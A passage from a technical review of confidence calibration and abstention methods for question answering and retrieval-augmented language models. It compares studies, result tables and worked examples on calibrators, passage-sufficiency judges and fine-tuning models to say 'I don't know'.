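*The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models* (2026) distinguishes attributions for a single generated token from attributions for a whole span of generated text. The choice matters for a calibrator because if a model answers "New Orleans" when the right answer is "New York", the attributions for "New" may look sound. Many commercial models also don't provide the probabilities that LIME needs. *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* (2026) adapts LIME to this case by masking whole sentences and measuring how much the generated text deteriorates. It also notes that open-ended text has no known correct attributions to compare the results with.

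The most detailed explanations so far come from inside the model. In *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph*, Zhao, Koishekenov and colleagues (2025) replaced parts of Meta's language model Llama 3.1 8B with components whose features are easier to interpret. For each step of a written solution, they traced which features influenced the output and drew the result as a graph. They then trained boosted trees to predict whether the step was correct from properties of the graph, such as its density and the number of active features. The table gives the AUROC on three kinds of problem, including GSM8K word problems.

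| Tested on | Best other method | Trained on the same task | Trained on one other task | Trained on all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic expressions | 0.588 | 0.759 | 0.458 to 0.616 | 0.652 |
| Arithmetic | 0.765 | 0.925 | 0.551 to 0.696 | 0.905 |
| GSM8K | 0.626 | 0.702 | 0.444 to 0.570 | 0.706 |

The classifier beats all the other methods when its training data includes the test task. When it is trained on a single different task, it beats the best of them in only one of six cases and does worse than chance in two. Detailed explanations therefore did not reveal signs of error that held across tasks. Training on all three tasks restores most of the performance, but the training data then includes the test task.

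Zhao and colleagues could also test faithfulness more directly than LIME allows. In one arithmetic problem, the model multiplied 7 by 14 before finishing the sum inside the brackets. The graph contained an unusually active feature associated with multiplication, and when they set that feature to zero, the model did the addition first and reached the right answer. This is good evidence that the feature contributed to that error, though it comes from a single case in a modified model. They consider the method too computationally demanding to be a practical verifier.

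## Calibrators for systems that retrieve their own passages

The base models described so far received a passage with each question, but many practical systems have to find their own. A retriever scores the passages in a large collection, such as Wikipedia, by how well they match the question. It passes the top few to a reader, which draws the answer from them. If the retriever finds the wrong passages, the answer can be wrong.

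Dhuliawala, Adolphs and colleagues (2022) give a typical case in *Calibration of Machine Reading Systems at Scale*. A user asks how many episodes of "Corrie" there have been, meaning the British soap opera *Coronation Street*. The retriever returns a passage about a different programme, which ran for ten episodes, and the reader answers "ten" with a probability of 0.99.

Reader models are often overconfident about passages that lack the answer because they usually train only on passages that contain it. Large language models have a similar problem. *Do Retrieval Augmented Language Models Know When They Don't Know?* (2025) found that calibration error rose when none of ten passages was helpful, but did not change significantly when more unhelpful passages were added around one helpful passage.

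### Confidence in the passages and in the answer

The probability of an answer $a$ to a question $q$ depends on both components:

$$P(a \mid q) = \sum_{D} P(D \mid q)\, P(a \mid q, D)$$

Here $D$ is a set of retrieved passages, $P(D \mid q)$ is the retriever's confidence in that set, and $P(a \mid q, D)$ is the reader's confidence in the answer given those passages. Suppose the retriever assigns two sets probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, and the reader assigns an answer a probability of 0.9 given the first set and 0.2 given the second. The answer's overall probability is then 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.62.

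Real systems can't compute the full sum because even 100 passages can form about 17 trillion sets of ten. A simple approximation uses only the top passage. In the "Corrie" example, the retriever gave its passage a probability of 0.49, which lowers the product to 0.49. A calibrator given both scores lowered it further, to 0.06.

### Results on Natural Questions

Zhang and colleagues tested calibrators on the version of Natural Questions without passages. Their extractive system retrieves 100 passages and returns the best span from the one with the highest passage score. Their generative model, a small version of the language model T5, retrieves no passages and answers using only its trained parameters.

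| Base model | Calibrator's inputs | Calibration accuracy | AUROC | Coverage at 80% accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extractive (41.0% accurate) | Raw scores | 65.9% | 0.652 | 10.4% |
| Extractive | Normalised scores | 72.2% | 0.745 | 28.9% |
| Extractive | Normalised scores and embeddings | 77.3% | 0.787 | 30.5% |
| Generative (25.5% accurate) | Likelihood of the answer | 89.3% | 0.866 | 10.4% |
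| Generative | Likelihood and embedding | 91.6% | 0.929 | 11.3% |

Normalising the scores nearly triples the extractive system's coverage. Passage scores become probabilities across all the retrieved passages, and answer scores become probabilities across the ten best spans in each passage. A raw score doesn't show how it compares with the other scores, so the same value can be far above them on one question and barely above them on another. The embeddings, which now include one for the answer's first and last tokens, add another 1.6 points.

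The calibrator for the generative model correctly classifies 91.6% of answers as right or wrong, but the system can answer only 11.3% of questions at 80% accuracy. This is partly because most of the model's answers are wrong. Always predicting "wrong" would be correct 74.5% of the time, and even a perfect ranking of the answers would let the system answer only about 32% of questions at that accuracy.

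The shortage of right answers also makes the 80% target harder to reach. To meet it, the system must show four right answers for every wrong one, but the model produces about three wrong answers for every right one. A right answer must therefore be nearly 12 times as likely as a wrong one to pass the threshold, compared with about 6 times for the extractive system.

Even so, 11.3% coverage at 80% accuracy is surprisingly low. The calibrator misjudges 8.4% of the answers, so it must correctly accept at least 17.1% (25.5 minus 8.4). Coverage at 80% accuracy can fall below that only if more than a fifth of the answers it accepts are wrong and the ones it is most confident in are not much more accurate than the rest. The training data may partly explain the result, because Zhang and colleagues drew the calibrators' questions from the Natural Questions training set, which the base models had apparently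 also learned from. If T5 had memorised some of those answers, the calibrator would have learned to overestimate T5's accuracy on new questions.

Zhang and colleagues also used the extractive calibrator to choose among 1,000 candidate answers, ten from each passage. Used this way, a calibrator can replace a wrong answer with a right one instead of only withholding it. But accuracy rose very little, from 41.0% to 41.4%.

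### Calibrating the retriever and reader together

Dhuliawala and colleagues compared three ways to calibrate a system that retrieves its own passages. The first adjusts only the reader's confidence and treats the retriever as perfect. The second calibrates each component against its own objective and multiplies the results. The third calibrates both together, based on whether the final answer is right.

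They tried several calibrators. Temperature scaling divides the raw scores by a constant before the softmax, and a constant above one makes the probabilities less extreme. Temperature prediction, a variant, uses a small network to choose a different constant for each question. The third type uses gradient-boosted trees that take the raw scores as input, much like the calibrators in earlier sections.

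The trees can use both components' scores directly, but fitting the temperatures jointly is harder. Training them requires knowing how a slight change in the retriever's temperature would affect the result. Selecting the top passages is all-or-nothing, so a slight change usually has no effect at all. Dhuliawala and colleagues replace this selection with a gradual one, called Gumbel top-$k$ sampling:

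1. Add random noise from a Gumbel distribution to every passage's score. Picking the passage with the highest noisy score is then equivalent to drawing one at random according to the softmax probabilities.
2. Instead of picking one passage outright, apply the softmax to the noisy scores, which gives every passage a fractional weight.
3. Lower each passage's score by an amount that grows with its weight $w$, by adding $\log(1 - w)$. This makes a passage that is already mostly selected less likely to be selected again.
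4. Repeat until there have been $k$ rounds, and add up each passage's weights.

For example, take three passages with noisy scores of 2, 1 and 0, and let $k = 2$. The weights are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09 in the first round and 0.45, 0.38 and 0.17 in the second, for totals of 1.12, 0.62 and 0.26. A slight change in any score changes the totals slightly, so gradient descent can adjust the temperatures. Another temperature, inside the sampler, gradually falls during training. This brings the totals closer to 1, 1 and 0, which is an ordinary selection of two passages.

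The table gives the expected calibration error in percent, where lower is better. This measure groups answers by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy across the groups. The generative system here takes retrieved passages as input, unlike T5 above. Claim verification means deciding whether retrieved sentences support or refute a statement.

| Task | Uncalibrated | Calibrator | Reader only | Separately | Jointly |
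|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extractive answers | 37.1 | Trees | 4.68 | 12.74 | 2.96 |
| | | Temperature scaling | 8.56 | 10.32 | 2.94 |
| Generated answers | 55.1 | Trees | 5.40 | 11.35 | 4.21 |
| | | Temperature scaling | 47.31 | 33.47 | 3.75 |
| Claim verification | 7.02 | Trees | 1.66 | 26.73 | 0.98 |
| | | Temperature scaling | 1.42 | 16.35 | 1.15 |

Joint calibration is best in every row, but how much it helps depends on the calibrator. For generated answers, temperature scaling works well only when it includes the retriever, while trees that use only the reader's scores remove most of the error.

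Dhuliawala and colleagues blame the poor results of separate calibration on the retriever's labels. Question answering datasets often don't mark which passages support an answer, so a passage counts as correct if it contains the answer string. For a question about who won the women's world cup in 2017, a passage saying that a world cup would be held in England counts as correct because it contains the answer, "England". A retriever calibrated on such labels will be too confident.

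This can't be the main reason in claim verification, where separate calibration does worse than no calibration even though annotators marked the evidence. Multiplying the two probabilities may also count the same failures twice. Suppose a calibrated reader has a confidence of 0.6 because it is right on 60% of questions, including those with bad passages. If the retriever estimates a 0.8 probability that the passages are relevant, the product is 0.48, although the true accuracy is still 60%.

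### Does better calibration improve abstention?

To measure abstention directly, Dhuliawala and colleagues also computed the risk-coverage area (lower is better).

| Confidence score | Extractive answers | Generated answers | Claim verification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncalibrated | 47.39 | 53.57 | 11.04 |
| Temperature scaling | 43.68 | 44.85 | 10.96 |
| Temperature prediction | 42.64 | 43.21 | 9.99 |
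| Trees | 44.21 | 39.10 | 3.53 |
| Best possible | 26.71 | 22.25 | 2.76 |

Temperature scaling can affect the ranking in these systems because its two temperatures change how much the retriever and reader each contribute. The trees close 91% of the gap between the uncalibrated system and a perfect ranking for claim verification, 46% for generated answers and only 15% for extractive answers. The table has no reader-only calibrators, so it doesn't show how much the retriever's confidence helps with abstention.

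Temperature scaling, the simplest method, was least affected by longer inputs. When the extractive reader received 50 passages instead of ten, the calibration error of temperature scaling stayed at about 2.9, while that of the trees rose from 2.96 to 5.10. The trees receive more features as the number of passages grows, which may make overfitting more likely.

To test a change of domain, Dhuliawala and colleagues calibrated the generative system on Natural Questions alone and added increasing shares of TriviaQA questions to the test set. The area for the uncalibrated system got much worse, but the areas for the calibrated ones stayed fairly steady, and the trees did best. This is encouraging because the calibrators were trained without out-of-domain questions. But the test sets mix two datasets, so the result doesn't show how well the calibrators rank answers within TriviaQA.

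The calibrators also improved abstention on a set of unanswerable questions, where the trees again did best. The retriever's score helps more with some of these questions than with others. For the query "who do you think you are book pdf", which isn't a question, the reader was 97% confident but the retriever was only 8% confident. Another user asked which Harry Potter film came out in 2008, when none did. The retriever found a passage about the 2009 film and gave it a probability of 79%, so its score was little help. The trees still lowered the system's confidence from 78% to 31%.

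Much of that reduction may not come from recognising bad questions, because the trees also lowered confidence in right answers. On generated answers, they lowered confidence by 46% for wrong answers and by 38% for right ones. From a starting confidence of 0.80, a wrong answer would fall to about 0.43 and a right one to about 0.50.

### Predicting whether a passage is useful

A more recent approach trains a small model to predict whether each passage will help the base model answer correctly. In *Uncertainty Quantification in Retrieval Augmented Question Answering*, the base model answers each training question from one passage at a time. A large language model judges whether the answer is right ($a$ = 1 or 0), and an entailment model rates how well the passage supports it ($e$, from 0 to 1). The passage's utility is $(a + e)/2$.

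A BERT-based predictor learns to rank passages by usefulness and to predict whether the answer will be right. For a new question, the system's confidence is the highest predicted utility among its five passages. When the ranking labels used only entailment, without the labels from the base model, the average AUROC fell from about 0.80 to 0.72.

The main alternative is p(true), in which the base model judges its own answer after seeing ten other sampled answers and 20 worked examples. With Google's Gemma 2 9B as the base model, the passage predictor's AUROC averaged 0.78 over six datasets, compared with 0.70 for p(true). With Llama 3.1 8B, the averages were 0.80 and 0.78. The predictor also needs much less computation because it runs a BERT-sized model five times, while p(true) generates many answers with a large model.

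The predictor transferred only partly from SQuAD to new datasets. The table gives the AUROC on each one, with Gemma 2 9B as the base model. Perplexity, which is higher when the model assigns a lower probability to its own answer, requires no training.

| Test dataset | Perplexity | p(true) with SQuAD examples | Passage predictor trained on SQuAD | Passage predictor trained on the test dataset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
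| Natural Questions | 0.64 | 0.67 | 0.66 | 0.72 |
| TriviaQA | 0.68 | 0.63 | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| WebQuestions | 0.52 | 0.63 | 0.57 | 0.70 |
| PopQA | 0.59 | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.84 |
| RefuNQ | 0.51 | 0.62 | 0.81 | – |

The predictor trained on SQuAD beats perplexity within each of the five datasets, so its advantage doesn't come only from telling the datasets apart. The advantage is large on TriviaQA, PopQA and RefuNQ but small on Natural Questions, where a difference of 0.02 could easily be chance with only 400 test questions. RefuNQ includes questions about invented things, such as "Who does the voice over in the Requirtion?", so the predictor may do well there by detecting that no passage mentions the name.

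The predictor can also give high scores to passages that share words with the question but don't help answer it. In one example, the question was which magazine with a yellow border first appeared in 1888. The passages were about other magazines, including one called *The Yellow Book*, but the predictor scored them highly, and the base model answered *The Yellow Book* instead of *National Geographic*. Taking the highest score is also a weakness for multi-hop questions, because one passage may not be enough to answer them.

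*Uncertainty Quantification for Multimodal Retrieval Augmented Generation* (2026) reports similar transfer for a learned score in systems that retrieve material to answer questions about images. With Qwen3-VL-4B, the baseline beat this score in only one of the six tests where the training and test datasets differed.

Some trained abstention methods judge only the question. In *Energy Landscapes Enable Reliable Abstention in Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Models for Healthcare*, Shankar, Wong and colleagues (2025) trained a scorer on 2.6 million questions derived from health guidelines. On difficult questions that resemble the ones it should accept, it reached an AUROC of 0.961, compared with 0.950 for a softmax classifier. Both values are much higher than the passage predictor's, but the task is closer to recognising the domain than to detecting wrong answers.

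### Combining sufficient context with confidence

Another option is to check whether the passages contain enough information to answer the question. *Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) defines a context as sufficient if it supports a definitive, plausible answer, so a judge can apply the test without the reference answer. "Ali lives in Paris" is not sufficient to say which country Ali lives in, because there is also a Paris in Texas. Adding that he took a train from Paris to Marseille makes it sufficient. Gemini 1.5 Pro's sufficiency labels matched human labels on 93% of 115 difficult examples.

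Abstaining whenever the context is insufficient would withhold many right answers. According to Joren and colleagues, leading models of 2024 correctly answered 35% to 62% of questions with insufficient context, in some cases because they knew the answer from training or guessed correctly between two options. *ERA* (2026) therefore divides questions by whether the model knows the answer and whether the passages contain it, and trains the model to abstain only when neither is true.

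Joren and colleagues combined the two kinds of evidence in a logistic regression that produces a confidence score. Its two inputs are a yes-or-no judgement of sufficiency from a 24-billion-parameter model and the base model's estimate of how likely its answer is to be right. On HotpotQA, adding the sufficiency judgement raised the accuracy of the answers shown by more than 10 points for Gemma 2 27B at the highest accuracy levels, and by more than five points for Gemini 1.5 Pro at about 70% coverage.

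The judgement made no difference for Gemma on MuSiQue, a harder multi-hop dataset, and its weight in the regression was zero. Gemma was right on only 18.4% of those questions. When a model usually fails even with sufficient context, knowing that the context is sufficient does not help much in predicting whether its answer is right.

Errors in the judgement also limit this approach. The judge in *S2G-RAG* (2026), which decides whether a system should retrieve more passages, wrongly accepted only 6.44% of insufficient contexts on HotpotQA but rejected 31.60% of sufficient ones. A wrong rejection leads to an extra search in a system that can retrieve again, but a system that relied on this judgement alone to decide when to abstain would abstain on many answerable questions.

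Judging the evidence from the base model's internal states may take less computation. *Knowing Before Answering* (2026) trained a logistic regression on the activations of one hidden layer, and found that it could reliably distinguish sufficient, insufficient and contradictory evidence in 16 language models. Prompting the models to make the distinction worked less well. Small models tended to answer regardless of the evidence, and large ones refused too often.

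*SURE-RAG* (Qiu, Han and Huang, 2026) deals with evidence spread over several passages. A trained verifier estimates whether each passage supports the answer, refutes it or does neither. A logistic regression then combines features of the whole set, including the strongest support, the strongest refutation and the disagreement between passages. On a benchmark built from HotpotQA, the method had an F1 score of 0.91, compared with 0.65 for averaging the verifier's outputs and 0.73 for GPT-4o as a judge.

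SURE-RAG's advantage did not transfer to HaluBench, an external test of whether answers contain hallucinations. Its F1 score for detecting unsafe answers there was 0.33, compared with 0.74 for GPT-4o. Qiu and colleagues conclude that checking whether evidence is sufficient on a controlled benchmark is a different problem from detecting natural hallucinations. They built the benchmark's examples of insufficient evidence by removing or replacing evidence, and natural errors may look quite different.

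Superficial features of constructed examples can also reveal their labels. In a pilot study on scientific claims, Qiu and colleagues found that a classifier using only text length scored 21% higher than their method, and one using only word overlap scored 41% higher. They therefore treated the pilot as a warning rather than as evidence for the method.

### Training the model itself to abstain

A calibrator leaves the base model's answers unchanged, but fine-tuning a model to abstain can make them worse. Joren and colleagues fine-tuned Mistral 7B on 2,000 MuSiQue questions, replacing the answers to 400 questions that had insufficient context with "I don't know". The model then abstained on 2.2% of test questions, down from 11.8% before fine-tuning, and its share of wrong answers rose from 59.4% to 74.8%. When the training data had no "I don't know" examples, the fine-tuned model never abstained,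 so the examples had some effect, but too little to offset the effect of training on ordinary answers.

Later work used more detailed training data. In *Learning Evidence Sufficiency Boundaries for Selective Answering in Grounded Multi-Hop QA*, Sato, Tanaka and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model on four versions of the context for each of 2,400 questions. The first two lacked necessary evidence, the third had just enough and the fourth had extra. The model learned to abstain on the first two and answer on the others. It began answering at the third version for 80.7% of test questions, compared with 78.1% for a simpler method that taught the model a rejection token. On unanswerable examples, it gave unsupported answers 9.5% of the time, compared with 10.1% for the simpler method. These unanswerable examples come from the same three benchmarks as the training data, although Sato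 and colleagues call the test external.

*DeclineCraft* (2026) tested fine-tuned models outside their training setting. Two versions of Trust-Align, which learns to abstain unless the retrieved documents state the answer, abstained correctly more often than before fine-tuning. But answer accuracy fell from 49.1% to 22.7% for the smaller version and from 57.9% to 24.5% for the larger one. Part of the drop arose because the benchmark also accepts answers from the model's own knowledge. The accuracy of Abstain-R1, which was trained without retrieved documents, fell much less, from 49.1% to 44.9%.

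## Small classifiers and fine-tuned transformers

Most of the calibrators described so far are small classifiers that use features chosen by researchers, such as lengths, probabilities or summed attributions. A developer could instead fine-tune a transformer, the type of network behind BERT and RoBERTa, to read the text itself and predict whether the base model's answer is right. The transformer would learn its own features. It might detect, for example, that a question asks for an exception, which lengths and probabilities can't show. But BERT-base has about 110 million parameters, and a calibrator is often trained on only a few thousand labelled questions.

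The broadest comparison in question answering found that a fine-tuned BERT calibrator did far worse than a random forest and even worse than MaxProb. Later work on large language models found that fine-tuning was necessary for good results. The calibrators in these studies had different inputs and amounts of data, which may explain more of the disagreement than the type of classifier does.

### Swapping one small classifier for another

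Kamath et al. and Zhang et al. found that the choice among small classifiers makes little difference. The table compares the effect of changing the classifier with the effect of changing the features, using the AUROCs that Zhang et al. report on familiar and unseen datasets. The first three rows use the embedding and the 2020 features, and the last row uses only MaxProb.

| Classifier | SQuAD and HotpotQA, familiar | SQuAD and HotpotQA, unseen | SQuAD and Natural Questions, familiar | SQuAD and Natural Questions, unseen |
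|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boosted trees | 0.685 | 0.669 | 0.770 | 0.704 |
| Logistic regression | 0.673 | 0.661 | 0.763 | 0.697 |
| Nearest neighbours | 0.670 | 0.658 | 0.758 | 0.693 |
| Boosted trees, MaxProb only | 0.580 | 0.565 | 0.715 | 0.667 |

Changing the classifier moves the AUROC by at most 0.015, while changing the features moves it by 0.037 to 0.105. A comparison between a forest and a transformer therefore has to control for their inputs, or it will mainly measure the value of those inputs.

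### Seventeen datasets

Varshney and colleagues compared confidence scores on 17 datasets covering question answering, natural language inference, and duplicate detection (judging whether two sentences mean the same thing). They used BERT-base as the base model throughout and tested each score on data from the model's training domain, on other datasets, and on adversarial data designed to mislead models.

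They trained three calibrators. One is a random forest classifier with the 2020 features, adapted for sentence pairs by replacing the passage and answer lengths with the lengths of the two sentences and adding the predicted label. Another is a BERT-base model fine-tuned to predict correctness from the input text. The remaining one is a random forest regressor, which predicts a number instead of a class. For an answer to which the base model gives a probability $m$, its target is

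$$s = \begin{cases} \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{m}{2} & \text{if the answer is right} \\ \tfrac{1}{2} - \tfrac{m}{2} & \text{if it is wrong} \end{cases}$$

If the base model gives an answer a probability of 0.9, the regressor's target is 0.95 when the answer is right and 0.05 when it is wrong. At a probability of 0.2, the targets are 0.60 and 0.40, so the regressor learns most from answers the base model was confident in.

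This target can rank less accurate answers above more accurate ones. If a group of answers with probability $m$ is right a fraction $p$ of the time, the average target is $\frac{1}{2} + m(p - \frac{1}{2})$. When $p$ is below one half, a higher $m$ lowers the average. Answers with $m = 0.9$ that are right 40% of the time would average 0.41, while answers with $m = 0.3$ that are right 35% of the time would average 0.455. In practice, the regressor and the classifier performed almost identically on question answering.

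The table gives the risk-coverage area (lower is better) for base models trained on SQuAD. The column for other datasets averages results on the five unfamiliar datasets from the 2020 experiments.

| Confidence score | SQuAD | Other datasets | Adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|
| MaxProb | 6.71 | 46.73 | 33.69 |
| Dropout, 10 runs | 6.06 | 44.56 | 33.34 |
| Dropout, 30 runs | 6.00 | 44.35 | 33.05 |
| Random forest classifier | 6.15 | 45.93 | 33.27 |
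| Random forest regressor | 6.25 | 45.94 | 33.18 |
| BERT calibrator | 14.72 | 60.31 | 47.87 |

The BERT calibrator's area on SQuAD is more than double MaxProb's. For the BERT-base model of Kamath and colleagues, a random ranking would have an area of about 19 on SQuAD and an average of 61 on the other five datasets. If the two base models were about equally accurate, the BERT calibrator ranked answers better than chance on SQuAD, but barely so on unfamiliar datasets. Varshney and colleagues don't name the adversarial data they used for question answering, so it's unclear what kind of attack the last column covers.

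Dropout has the lowest area in all three columns. On the unfamiliar datasets, ten runs give about 90% of the improvement that 30 runs give, so dropout can need much less compute than it did in the 2020 experiments.

### No consistent winner

On the other two tasks, the best method depends on the data. The next table gives the risk-coverage area on datasets other than the one used for training. QQP contains pairs of questions from Quora, and MRPC contains pairs of sentences that may be paraphrases. SNLI, MNLI and DNLI are natural language inference datasets, and DNLI uses sentences from dialogues.

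| Trained on | MaxProb | Dropout, 30 runs | Random forest classifier | BERT calibrator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QQP | 31.72 | 23.61 | 31.09 | 38.25 |
| MRPC | 40.46 | 38.21 | 39.82 | 39.75 |
| SNLI | 23.34 | 23.81 | 22.47 | 34.74 |
| MNLI | 16.48 | 16.18 | 14.16 | 26.12 |
| DNLI | 53.59 | 53.67 | 52.35 | 53.58 |

Dropout lowers the area by eight points for the model trained on QQP but slightly worsens it for two of the three natural language inference models. The random forest improves on MaxProb in every row, by 0.6 to 2.3 points. When question answering is included, the random forest beats MaxProb on unfamiliar datasets for all six training sets.

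On adversarial data, however, the forest does worse than MaxProb by 0.3 to 1.2 points for the five training sets in this table. Varshney and colleagues conclude that no method beats MaxProb both consistently and by a considerable margin. That is a fair reading of their results, but they are wrong that every method falls short of MaxProb on adversarial data, since both forests and both versions of dropout do slightly better in question answering.

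The BERT calibrator has a worse area than MaxProb in 14 of 18 comparisons across six training sets and three kinds of test data. Two of its four wins are on unfamiliar datasets, one for MRPC and one for DNLI, the latter by only 0.01 points.

### Why the 2020 gains did not appear

Kamath and colleagues reported larger gains in 2020 for mixed training and test data, but those gains nearly vanished when the test questions were all of one kind. The small gains here are consistent with that finding, because Varshney and colleagues trained their calibrators only on held-out data from the base model's own domain and tested familiar and unfamiliar data separately. Their study leaves open whether training on a mix of domains would help on other tasks.

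It also leaves open how a BERT calibrator would do in the mixed setting. The calibrator might look much better there, because a model that reads the text can easily recognise a *Jeopardy!* clue or a news article. The improvement could then come entirely from telling the datasets apart.

### Why the BERT calibrator did badly

Varshney and colleagues suggest that the embeddings of right and wrong cases usually don't differ much, so a model has trouble predicting correctness directly from the text. They don't test this explanation, but the plot by Zhang and colleagues gives it some support, because a straight line separated datasets far better than it separated right answers from wrong ones.

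Embeddings contain some information about correctness, since the calibrator that Zhang and colleagues built on a standard BERT model beat MaxProb. Part of that success may come from a weak baseline. Their MaxProb for reading comprehension was the sum of the raw start and end scores, not a softmax probability, and raw scores are harder to compare between questions. Their test sets also combined several datasets. Even so, the result would be hard to explain if the text contained no information about errors.

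A simpler explanation for the 2022 result is that the BERT calibrator had less useful information than the forests. It read the input text, while the forests received the base model's probabilities. The 2020 forest also did much worse than MaxProb without those probabilities. The gap between the forest and BERT in 2022 may be weak evidence about whether a transformer is a good classifier for this purpose.

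On DNLI, the base model's errors followed a pattern strong enough for the BERT calibrator to learn from text alone. The base model was right 94% of the time when it predicted that one sentence followed from the other, 91% when it predicted a contradiction, and only 76% when it predicted neither (neutral). On test data from DNLI itself, the random forest, which received the predicted label, lowered the area from MaxProb's 7.36 to 3.88. The BERT calibrator lowered it to 5.46, probably by recognising pairs of sentences that the base model would label as neutral.

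A shortage of errors to learn from could also have contributed. Varshney and colleagues don't report how many held-out examples they used, but a base model that is right 81% of the time would make only about 600 mistakes on 3,200 SQuAD questions, the number Kamath and colleagues used for their SQuAD-only calibrator. That is enough for a forest with seven features to learn how errors vary with the top probability. But a transformer has to learn which of the text's many properties matter, and it can easily fit accidental ones, such as a topic on which the base model happened to fail several times.

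Two more experiments would distinguish between these explanations. One would give the BERT calibrator the predicted answer and its probability along with the text. The other would remove the probabilities from the forest's inputs and compare the two calibrators on the same labelled questions.

### Learning the system's score from the question

A transformer can do much better when it learns to predict the base model's confidence instead of its correctness. The filter in *Will this Question be Answered?* (Garg and Moschitti, 2021) reads only the question and estimates the score a full question answering system would give its best answer. If the estimate is too low, the system skips the question without searching for documents or running the answering model.

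Let $M(q, \bar{s})$ be the highest score the system gives to any candidate answer in the set $\bar{s}$ that it retrieved for question $q$, and let $F(q)$ be the filter's output. One version of the filter minimises the squared error $(F(q) - M(q, \bar{s}))^2$. Another is trained to predict whether $M(q, \bar{s})$ exceeds the system's threshold. Neither version needs answers marked right or wrong, so the training set can be very large.

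The next table gives the results for the version trained on a fixed threshold of 0.5, with a RoBERTa-base filter. Recall is the share of all test questions that the system answers correctly. ASNQ is a version of Natural Questions in which the system picks a whole sentence as its answer, and WikiQA contains questions from Bing. The largest dataset consists of questions to Amazon's assistant Alexa. The share of questions that the system would itself decline can be calculated from its precision and recall.

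| Dataset | Training questions | Declined by the system | Removed by the filter | Recall lost (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WikiQA | 873 | 14% | 2.9% | 0.8 |
| SQuAD | 87,342 | 29% | 9.4% | 2.3 |
| ASNQ | 57,242 | 45% | 17.8% | 2.9 |
| Alexa | 1,000,000 | – | 43.2% | 5.0 |

The filter removes many questions with a modest loss of correct answers, though on the three public datasets it removes less than half as many as the system would decline. It can still reduce processing time substantially, because the system scores about 400 candidate sentences for each ASNQ question, while the filter processes only the short question. When Garg and Moschitti set the filter to remove 20% of the questions, the time to process the test set fell from 531 to 433 seconds.

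WikiQA's 873 training questions were too few, so Garg and Moschitti first trained that filter on ASNQ. They note that this kind of training, in which one model learns to imitate another, often requires millions of examples.

### Imitating confidence or predicting errors

Garg and Moschitti also trained the same RoBERTa models to predict whether the system's answer would be right. These correctness filters did worse overall than the filters that estimated the system's score. On ASNQ with a system threshold of 0.7, the correctness filter removed 38.5% of the questions and lost 6.2 points of recall, while the score filter removed 47.1% and lost 6.4 points. On SQuAD at the same threshold, the two were close. The correctness filter removed 34.3% of the questions and lost 8.7 points, and the score filter removed 36.5% and lost 8.2 points.

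On the Alexa questions, the correctness filter had only 2,500 labelled questions, while the filter trained to imitate the system's decisions had a million. The two had equal amounts of data on the public datasets, but Garg and Moschitti set each filter's threshold to agree as closely as possible with the system's own decisions to answer or abstain, which favours the filter trained to imitate them.

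The score is easier to learn partly because it gives more information per question. Suppose the system is right on 80% of one type of question. Labels that mark each answer as right (1) or wrong (0) then have a standard deviation of 0.4, so it takes 64 labelled questions to estimate the accuracy with a standard error of 0.05. If the system's scores on these questions have a standard deviation of 0.1, four scores are enough to estimate their average equally well. However, the average score measures the system's confidence rather than its accuracy.

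This difference limits what the filter can do for abstention. A perfect copy of the system's score would rank answers identically and so have the same risk-coverage curve. The filter saves computation, but its training gives it no way to find errors the system makes confidently. Varshney and colleagues cite Garg and Moschitti as the precedent for their BERT calibrator, but they trained the calibrator on correctness, so it is closer to the filter that did worse.

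The filter's mistakes also show that a transformer can learn cues such as the familiarity of a name from questions alone. It passed "Was Jennifer Lopez a cheerleader for the Lakers?", which the system then declined to answer. According to Garg and Moschitti, the filter wrongly predicted that the system could answer a question about popular names. It removed "Does Ahsoka Tano appear in the Mandalorian?" because those names were not in its training data, but the system would have answered the question. Documents are often available for familiar names, so the cue is useful on average, but it could fail badly on a new subject. Garg and Moschitti left tests on new domains to future work.

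### Fine-tuning a language model to judge answers

The transformers in the studies above received the input but not the base model's answer. A calibrator that also receives the answer can check whether it fits the question. *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes* (2022) describes a system that supports its answers with quotations from documents and declines a question when a reward model gives its answer a low score. The reward model is a language model trained to score responses according to human judgements.

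When the system attempted 70% of the questions, people rated more than 80% of its answers as both plausible and supported by the quotation. The reward model's score gave better results than two scores based on the answer's likelihood. The reward model had learned from human judgements, and these answers were also judged by people rather than by exact match, so its training suited the test unusually well.

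Kapoor, Gruver and colleagues make the strongest case for learned features in *Large Language Models Must Be Taught to Know What They Don’t Know* (2024). They fine-tuned language models on answers graded as right or wrong and found that about a thousand graded examples were enough to outperform the baseline methods. They also report that a calibrator has to adjust the language model's features to perform well, and that training a small classifier on unchanged features was not enough.

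Adjusting every weight of a large model would take a lot of memory, so Kapoor and colleagues used low-rank adaptation, or LoRA. This method keeps each original weight matrix $W$ fixed and learns a small correction to it:

$$W' = W + BA$$

If $W$ is a $4{,}096 \times 4{,}096$ matrix, it contains about 16.8 million weights. With a rank of 8, $B$ is $4{,}096 \times 8$ and $A$ is $8 \times 4{,}096$, so together they have 65,536 weights, about 0.4% as many as $W$. The correction can change what the model's features represent, but it has much less capacity to memorise the training questions than full fine-tuning.

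This helps explain how a model with billions of parameters can learn from a thousand examples when BERT apparently could not learn from its held-out data. The larger model already contains a lot of information about the subjects of the questions and may be able to answer many of them itself, so fine-tuning only has to teach it to express a judgement it can largely make already. BERT-base was no better at answering the questions than the BERT-base model it was judging, and it had to learn from the labels alone which inputs that model would get wrong.

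Small classifiers on fixed features can still do well when the features capture what the classifier needs to predict. In the 2026 experiments on retrieved passages, logistic regression on activations from one hidden layer was enough to recognise sufficient and contradictory evidence. It may be easier to tell from a model's activations whether the evidence is sufficient than whether the model's answer is right.

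### Choosing between them

The main approaches differ as much in what they require as in how they learn.

| Calibrator | What it reads | Training data | Access to the base model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest of Kamath and colleagues | Two lengths and five probabilities | 3,200 labelled questions | Output probabilities |
| Boosted trees of Zhang and colleagues | Embedding and 2020 features | About 3,200 labelled questions | Internal vectors and dropout |
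| BERT calibrator of Varshney and colleagues | Input text | Held-out labelled data, size not reported | Graded answers only |
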